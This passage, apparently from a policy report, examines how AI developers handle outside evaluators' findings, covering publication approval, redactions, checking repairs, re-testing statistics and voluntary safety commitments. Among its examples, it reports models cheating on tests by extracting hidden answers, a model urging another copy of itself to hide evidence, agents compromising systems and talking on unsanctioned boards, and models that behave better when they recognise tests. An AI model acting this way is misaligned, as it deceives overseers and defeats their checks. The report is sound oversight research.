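| GPT-4o (OpenAI's own testers) | OpenAI, after withdrawing the update | Earlier version restored; new launch rules promised | Users could see the withdrawal |
| Claude Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Monitoring, testing and alignment training | UK AISI tested newer models in a simulation |

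None of these developers denied the finding, and all reported changing something. The remedy depended on the fault. OpenAI could close a security hole in a day and restore an old version of GPT-4o within a few days, but a tendency to deceive or to attack outsiders took several rounds of retraining, or improved only in later models. Outside follow-up checks were most common where the evaluator had continuing access. UK AISI could retest OpenAI's safeguards every few weeks, whereas Apollo's contract was to assess one model snapshot.

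These cases don't show how often outside warnings lead to repairs. In most of them the developer chose to publish, and it is easier to publish a warning along with a repair. In the others, the developer could hardly have kept quiet, because ChatGPT's users had already seen the flattery and Mythos 5 had approached strangers on a public website. Warnings that a developer heard and rejected would rarely become public this way, and neither would faults that it fixed without telling anyone. These two omissions would bias an estimated success rate in opposite directions, so the size of the overall bias is unknown and its direction uncertain.

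Publishing also exposes a developer to criticism. Anthropic printed Apollo's advice and admitted that results were missing, which is the only reason critics could ask why Apollo did not return. A company that left out the same advice would not have faced that question. When Opus 4 came out, Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing model cards. Nobody outside government and the companies can say how many of CAISI's 40-plus assessments found serious problems.

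## Who decides what the public learns about a finding?

The developer usually settles who decides what the public learns before testing starts, in the contract it asks the evaluator to sign. Some contracts with publication review only let the developer cut passages, and an evaluator who has to remove a technical detail can still warn the public. Others let the developer refuse permission to publish, which may force the evaluator to keep the warning private.

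METR's terms are the easiest to compare because METR describes them in its reports. Other evaluators may have signed stricter or looser ones.

### OpenAI's right of approval

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR noted that no other report then on its website had required this. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the cuts in a forum comment. They included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI, and details of METR's "assurance checklist". The checklist is a set of questions about things METR cannot see for itself, such as whether training pushed the model to hide its reasoning. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

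OpenAI had the same right over METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. In a footnote, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text for confidential material and intellectual property but not change the conclusions about risk. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore told readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight". Communications staff took part in the check, although their usual concern is the company's image rather than trade secrets. METR reported making no change that it considered problematic.

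Once a model is public, METR is free to publish any conclusion that depends only on public access, and other researchers can repeat the tests behind it. The conclusions OpenAI could block are mostly those that depend on its private answers, so other researchers can't check them.

METR's forecast in the Codex-Max report shows how much a published conclusion can depend on information the public can't see. METR wanted an upper limit on the time horizon of the models OpenAI might build in the following six months. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Codex-Max had a time horizon of about two hours and 42 minutes, and METR's worst-case extrapolation reached 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR had to assume how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its released ones, and chose 60 days. OpenAI then shared confidential information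 about this gap, and METR wrote that it believed its more cautious limit of 20 hours was justified. Readers can follow the extrapolation but can't check the information METR used to justify the 20-hour limit. METR itself accepted OpenAI's assurances as true without verifying them.

METR's review of gpt-oss went through the same process. METR had asked OpenAI for clear High criteria, and its review originally compared the published paper with an earlier draft to explain how OpenAI had handled that request. OpenAI considers the content of its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so and reported that its conclusions stayed the same. But readers did not learn what had changed between the draft and the final paper, which might have shown whether OpenAI had considered saying more.

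Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Details of a safeguard can help people get around it, and details of training can help competitors. METR itself defends checking reports for accidental leaks, since a developer that could not rely on confidentiality would presumably share less. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work on site may come across secrets unrelated to their assignment. They also mention a less sympathetic worry, that evaluators will uncover improprieties that harm the company's reputation or create legal risks. The public has an obvious interest in hearing about such improprieties. These reasons are much stronger grounds for cutting technical details than for blocking a conclusion about risk, and Charnock and colleagues propose a narrow right to redact that would leave editorial control with the evaluator.

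### Reviewing the redactions

Anthropic tried a different arrangement in 2025 for a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the shortened version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers what Anthropic removed from the report and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with it. The cuts were fairly small and concerned how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred and gave two reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially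 sensitive information. METR agreed that the removed passages fitted those reasons and judged that Anthropic had struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's.

Part of Anthropic's argument for low risk was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic had removed the evidence for this claim, and METR recommended summarising that evidence. The final report states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4, but does not disclose the estimate. METR thought that was appropriate, and identified the removed evidence as the only redacted content that mattered to its assessment. Readers still cannot check the estimate, but they know that METR has seen it.

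This is better than an unexplained redaction, but METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist. According to a footnote, an earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the remaining issues were new, and Anthropic had dealt with many of the old ones by revising its report. Reviews should lead to such revisions, but without the footnote the public would not have known about the earlier problems or that Anthropic had fixed them. For the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published separate reviews of Anthropic's February and March versions and explained how the two reviews differed.

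Anthropic still received criticism despite its openness. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". One problem was a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

That review also showed that a reviewer who examines only a company's redactions will miss evidence the company never put in the draft. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had not asked for comment on any specific redactions, but its argument relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and the survey, none of which it had published in full. METR did not assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

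### A report that needed no approval

METR gained more freedom in a project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The project examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop.

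None of the four companies had the right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company decided which of its nonpublic information METR could disclose, and could have the rest removed or made anonymous.

METR states at the top of the report that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful, but METR alone judged what counted as important. It acknowledges that "a number of interesting pieces of color" supporting its main claims were removed without a specific notice. Outsiders need such details to judge whether a conclusion is right, even though the details may not change it.

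A company could also withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its nonpublic information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. The report names four participants. There may well have been no fifth, but readers cannot tell whether another company dropped out after seeing an unwelcome draft. Withdrawing unannounced would protect the developer with the most to hide better than any redaction could.

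A month later, for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR again needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff, and again warned readers that OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions (METR, 2026). So the new terms applied to a single project rather than becoming METR's standard terms with OpenAI.

OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report, and it approved an unflattering one. METR caught Sol cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The cheating made the main measurement almost useless, because Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. Drawing on incidents OpenAI had shared, METR also disclosed that Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to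 conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This is decent evidence that OpenAI did not use its approval right to remove everything embarrassing, although nobody outside can compare the report with one that OpenAI blocked.

### Limiting the questions

Under the terms of the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could redact nonpublic information, except for an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cuts the report points out.

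The investigation's scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. Redwood Research (2026) explains that the agreement limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. Almost all the data came from July 7 to 13. OpenAI later told a security conference that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and continued to compromise its own systems after July 13. The investigators could not pursue either matter. OpenAI did invite them back twice for more data and experiments when the original two days proved too short, so it was not simply trying to minimise their access.

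US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September to ask why OpenAI had supplied data for such a short period and whether it had refused the investigators anything. By then other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had rejected any recommendation from its own Safety and Security Committee, a kind of advice outsiders rarely see, and if so, what it was.

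A developer can also use a limited investigation to answer wider questions. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked OpenAI in August to release its logs of the incidents. OpenAI referred him to its blog post, its conference presentation, and the METR and Redwood assessments. Casar called the response insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. The investigators had been open about what they could not examine, but their report did not provide the records Casar wanted.

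### Why an evaluator might soften a report

A developer can influence a report without using a right to block it. An evaluator that wants access to the next model may choose milder wording or drop a criticism before the developer sees a draft, so a record of redactions would not show the change.

METR described some of this pressure in its Frontier Risk Report, writing that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decision to offer a silent exit. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Careful authors drop such claims anyway, but readers should worry that METR might have kept a flattering claim of the same quality, since it would have annoyed nobody.

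Money is a smaller part of the problem. METR takes no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies, including what METR estimates was about $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation.

Access is harder to replace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three were all of open-weight Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can test a closed American model after release without a partnership, but it would not normally see the model's raw reasoning or hear about internal incidents.

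METR also restricts what its own staff know. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing (METR, 2026). They refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but also means fewer colleagues can question a softened sentence.

METR responds to such doubts by saying that it stands by its claims and conclusions, and that no developer's review has changed them. It has published criticism of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes this credible. The response is more convincing for the main conclusions, where METR would risk its reputation by misleading readers, than for the details and comparisons it acknowledges leaving out. Outsiders would often need these to tell whether a developer had dealt with a problem.

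### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees being willing to talk to them, which a contract can't guarantee. When METR interviewed Anthropic staff during the 2025 sabotage review, its follow-up questions helped the company notice an internal misunderstanding about whether its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

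In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 8, they published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. OpenAI answered the next day that it had "parted ways" with them the week before, after what it called a thorough investigation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company accused them of violating clear policies on handling sensitive information.

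*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the researchers' and OpenAI's accounts of the firings. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI denied this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

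Both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more harshly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge whether the breach was serious.

The three researchers feared that how OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. That seems plausible even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure which conversations with METR are safe. Altman had recently committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and the letter urged OpenAI to keep that promise. The dispute did not end METR's work with the company, since METR published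 its critical report on OpenAI's agent monitoring later that month.

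## Can an outsider tell whether anything changed?

When a developer announces that it has fixed a problem an outside evaluator found, it is claiming that it changed something, that the model now behaves differently, and that the evaluator's report caused the change. Outsiders need different evidence for each claim.

Developers make changes inside the company, so the best evidence of a change is internal, such as the old and new training data, the code of a filter or a dated log of who altered what. Testing the model is a poor substitute. For example, Anthropic wrote that it had restored a missing dataset before releasing Claude Opus 4, but nobody can confirm that by questioning the model. A model can memorise a document without ever repeating it, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains, so its answers reveal little about its training data.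 The paper also warns that a developer can publish what a transparency law requires without changing its practices.

To show that the model behaves differently, someone has to run the same test on the old and new versions, under the same conditions and enough times to rule out chance. The tester does not need to know what the developer did. Proof that the developer retrained the model does not show that the fault is gone, because retraining can fail to fix it.

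Whether the report caused the change depends on what the developer would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly. Outsiders have to rely on dates, the developer's explanation, and comparisons with companies that received no report.

### Matching the tested model to the released one

A before-and-after comparison requires access to both versions. If the evaluator tested a snapshot that the developer never released, customers can't test it, so only the developer or an evaluator who still has access can make the comparison.

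Outsiders can't easily tell even which version of a model was released. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked what nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, publish about the models they offer through an API. All nine gave their models versioned names, and seven published numerical safety results. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a customer was the one in the published evaluation.

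Anthropic came closest to identifying the version it tested. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers could request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI did not say which dated version produced the results.

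One person did all the scoring, so some individual scores may be debatable. The finding that no developer supports a full check is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each score of zero across the sample.

Developers also change models after release. A silent update changes how a deployed system behaves without a public notice that ties the change to a named version and date. Even announced updates can mislead a tester who relies on the model's name. DeepSeek released ten successive versions under the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months, so a researcher who tested "deepseek-chat" twice could easily have tested two different models.

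Outsiders can detect some of these changes cheaply. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before choosing each one it calculates a probability for every possible token. Some APIs return the highest of these probabilities as logarithms. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used them to monitor 189 endpoints for more than four months. Each endpoint was one model on one company's service. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token back.

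The probabilities vary slightly even when nobody has changed anything, because other customers' requests and the chip used affect the calculation. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities over 24 requests, compared each average with the next, and flagged only shifts far outside the endpoint's normal variation. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of further training. It would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

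The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten companies, and none at OpenAI. Thirty-four of them affected open-weight models, which hosting companies often run in place of the original developer. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details.

The method can't show whether a model was retrained or is just running on a new chip or new software, or whether it got better or worse. It also needs probabilities that most services withhold. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) removes that last restriction with a method that needs only the model's ordinary output, and tests it on 131 endpoints. An evaluator could use either method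 to decide when to run the real test again.

Running that test may break the developer's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere banned it in most circumstances. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, banned uses that help build competing products, and a company could stretch that wording to cover a benchmark. This is a broad definition of a restriction, but a researcher without a lawyer may not want to risk breaking the terms.

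### Repairs that leave the model alone

When a developer repairs the safeguards around a model by adding a filter or rewriting the system prompt, the repair may reach customers of one service but not another. For example, according to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have.

A tester using the finished product sees the combined effect of the model and its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should report results both with and without the safeguards, and found that most reported only one or the other. Their example compares two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-4o and o1. Both scored 70–75% on harmless-looking questions that measure potentially dangerous knowledge of chemistry, so they knew about the same amount. But when the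 researchers rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives usable advice on chemical weapons, and the developer adds a filter. Re-testing the public product would show a large improvement, but re-testing the model without the filter would show none. The filter may be adequate against casual users, but it does nothing if someone steals the weights.

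### Tests that outsiders cannot repeat

Evaluators and developers keep many of their tests private, often with good reason. A developer could train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and some questions are themselves hazardous. But outsiders cannot repeat a private test, so they have to rely on what the developer writes about any changes.

In 2025, developers published too little detail for outsiders to tell whether anything had changed. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. None of the three included a sample question from its chemical and biological benchmarks, a full account of how the testers got the best performance out of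 the model, or a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons, so readers could not tell whether it required planning or only the recall of facts.

Small details of a test can hide a change. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended version, which requires picking out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. This was not concealment, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. The same thing could happen when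 a developer uses an easy test to re-test a repaired model.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model does something harmful in 10% of runs, and the developer says it has cut the rate to 5%. By the usual standards, a test of that claim should give a false alarm only 5% of the time if nothing has changed (5% significance) and should detect a real fall of this size 80% of the time (80% power). A standard approximation gives the number of runs needed on each version:

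(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so small improvements take many runs to confirm. With 100 runs on each version, the evaluator would miss a real halving of the failure rate almost three times out of four.

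Large changes are much easier to detect. Running each model 15 to 20 times would usually be enough to detect a fall from roughly 80% to 30%, like the one Anthropic reported between Claude Mythos 5 and newer models.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the new version passes 100 runs without failing, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of passing all 100 runs, and 5% is the conventional cutoff for ruling a rate out. Ruling out failure rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. That takes little compute for a one-line question but a great deal for an agent that works for hours on each attempt.

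All these figures assume that the runs are independent and cover the situations people care about. An evaluator who repeats one prompt 430 times learns only how the model responds to that prompt. Developers also publish many results at once. Among 20 independent tests of an unchanged model, about one would show a statistically significant change by chance.

### When the model recognises the test

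More runs cannot show whether a model has really improved if it behaves better only because it has recognised the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If the old version never suspects a test and the new version suspects one in half its runs, the measured failure rate falls from 10% to 5%. An evaluator with 430 runs on each version would probably confirm the fall, even though the new version would misbehave just as often as the old one in real use.

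Test recognition may explain some of the newer Claude models' improvement in UK AISI's replay of the Mythos 5 incident.

An evaluator can check whether a repaired model behaves well only because it recognizes tests by varying how artificial the scenarios look. If the model behaves equally well in crude and convincing scenarios, test recognition becomes a less likely explanation, though a model that recognizes both as tests would produce the same result. This is better than comparing only the runs in which the model does not mention a test, because a model can suspect a test without writing so, and those runs may differ in other ways, such as by including more realistic scenarios.

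Records of how the model behaves in real use would be better evidence than any simulation, but the developer holds them. This is a practical argument for the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, which could give outsiders access.

### How much of what developers publish can outsiders check?

Without that access, outsiders mostly work from system cards and similar documents. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It used a six-part rubric to score whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information the developer had released with it. About 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the developer ran the test, and lack of access to what a reader would need to repeat it.

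Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample and a looser standard. It covered 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same benchmarks. Mahule rated the claims on a three-point scale and judged 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. For safety claims, the figures were 26.3% and 28.1%.

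The two percentages measure different things, since a document can support a claim well and still omit what a reader would need to repeat the test. Mahule's sample also includes HELM's reports, which developers did not write. Both studies measured whether readers could check or trust the claims, and a claim that can't be checked may still be true. Neither study reports a separate figure for claims about repairs, which are probably harder to check than most because checking them requires evidence about two versions of a model.

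Outsiders have an easier job when they want a developer to change a published policy, because they can read the policy again later. In February 2024 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged AI developers to require more safeguards from businesses that build products on their models. By that autumn it had reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta again. According to the Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), none of the six had made the changes it recommended. It listed four as urgent:

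- a way for the public to report harmful output directly to the developer
- safety filters that are on by default
- standard transparency reports
- better safety documentation for the businesses

The result is clear, but the standard was strict. None of the six companies had the full set of measures, though all six already offered safety filters and Microsoft reviewed requests to weaken its abuse monitoring. The think tank was also grading the response to its own advice, and public policies would not show whether a company had begun enforcing its existing rules more strictly. None of the six had asked for this advice, so the result is weak evidence of how they treat findings from an evaluator they invited.

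### Did the report cause the change?

A developer may already know about a problem when the evaluator reports it, and might have fixed it anyway. Anthropic, for example, already knew about much of what Apollo Research found in Claude Opus 4. The report is more likely to have prompted a fix that follows it quickly. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent within a day of CAISI's report, which makes another explanation unlikely. The evaluator's influence is also more likely when the developer adopts an unusual suggestion than when it makes a general improvement it may already have planned.

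The clearest before-and-after study of an outside audit involves an earlier kind of AI that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, on photographs of members of parliament. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on the group they classified best. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

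Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups on which each product did worst and best:

| Product | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
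|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

This is strong evidence that the products' behaviour changed, because outsiders ran the same test twice and did not share the photographs with any of the companies in between. Their independence mattered because IBM, in its own replica of the audit, counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

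The evidence that the audit caused the improvements is weaker but still fairly good. All three companies in the first audit released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they did. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not cover, performed in 2018 roughly as the audited companies had in 2017. But nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have been improving too, perhaps from a worse start. Kairos had also publicly responded to the first audit, so the audit may have influenced it as well. The comparison also covers only five companies, none of them chosen at random.

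Publicity may also have caused much of the change. The New York Times covered the first audit, and each company could see how its rivals had scored. A confidential report to a single AI developer creates neither kind of pressure, so the study is better evidence for the effect of naming companies publicly than of telling them privately.

Later tests suggest that the improvements were real but narrow. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports October 2019 tests of Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. By then Amazon, like Microsoft, had faced a public audit of its gender classification, but Clarifai had not. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai. The celebrity photographs may have been easier than the parliamentary ones, so Amazon's score does not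 prove that its system improved, but it fits the earlier pattern.

When the same researchers tested the products on guessing age instead, the gap was about 29 points at both Microsoft and Amazon, and 11 at Clarifai. They suggested that companies may fix only the task that someone has publicly audited. Two years later, *Two-Face* (2021) still found bias against Black people in the Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ products when they classified gender, age and smiles.

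In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) tested gender classification again, using photographs of 6,579 cricketers from eight countries. Accuracy among the commercial products ranged from 98.2% for Microsoft to 38.1% for Face++, which had misclassified only 1.6% of the parliamentary photographs in 2018. The photographs were different, so this does not show that Megvii undid its repair to Face++. But the result is a reason for evaluators checking a repair to add new cases to the original test, since a product can pass the old one and still fail badly on people it did not include.

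## What do voluntary commitments require after a bad finding?

A developer could promise to answer its evaluators in writing, to delay a launch until it has dealt with their concerns, or to let them test the repaired model. AI companies have made many public safety promises since 2023, some jointly and some in their own policies, but most concern the testing itself. Several companies have also promised not to release a model that is too dangerous, but they decide for themselves whether it is.

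### What companies promised jointly

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. They promised "internal and external red-teaming" of their models, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and public reports on significant new models. They did not promise to reply to outside testers, to delay a release because of what the testers found, or to invite them back. A company could hire a red team, summarise its work, release the model unchanged and still keep these promises.

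Sixteen companies went further in May 2024 by making the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model exceeds them. It considers outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and it has to explain "how, if at all" it involves outsiders. If an evaluator concludes that a model is over the threshold and the company disagrees, the company can release the model without violating the commitments.

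The most recent joint commitment comes closest to requiring companies to fix the problems an evaluator finds. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's safety controls work. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the auditor's reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems. However, the accord is voluntary and relies on the company's own board to enforce the fixes. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

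### What the companies' own frameworks add

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model became dangerous before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment, as Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, argued that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

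Karnofsky's point is a serious objection to automatic pauses, because a developer has more reason to dispute a finding when accepting it would be expensive. But it is at least as good an argument for having someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold as for dropping the pause.

Anthropic's newer policy relies more on written risk reports and their reviewers. According to GovAI, an independent third party must review a report when both the model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the separate oversight body, can also request an outside review. Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers and promised it regular briefings. These changes let a body other than management call in an outside reviewer, but they do not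 give that reviewer a right to a written answer or a re-test.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards to reduce that risk. If OpenAI accepts the risk, it documents why, drawing on advice from its Safety Advisory Group and from external experts "as available and appropriate". OpenAI could use this document to answer an evaluator's objection point by point, but it could also meet the requirement without mentioning the objection.

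In a February 2025 account of how it kept its voluntary commitments, OpenAI wrote that it measured each risk before and after applying safety measures, to verify that the measures had worked before any release (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI, not the evaluator who found the problem, runs this re-test.

Google DeepMind's framework defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In December 2025, METR compared version 3.0 of the framework with 11 other companies' policies and listed it among the nine with conditions for halting a deployment. Google's own governance bodies judge whether its safeguards are adequate. As at OpenAI, an evaluator can delay a launch only by persuading the company that the risk is too high.

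### How well companies have kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

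A company that scores zero may have security measures it kept secret. Wang and colleagues reply that a company making a public commitment should proactively disclose how it meets that commitment, in a way others can verify. That seems right as a rule, though disclosing some security details would help thieves. Even a high score doesn't show that a company acts on outside testers' findings, because the White House commitments did not include doing so.

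The frameworks themselves scored lower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, rated 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

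Most of the 12 companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. SaferAI's researchers rated what the companies had written, not what they did, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. Anthropic ranked first, but the ranking predates its decision to drop the pause commitment.

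A better test of a promise is what a company does when keeping it would be inconvenient. Gallagher describes several cases tracked by The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies and is critical of them:

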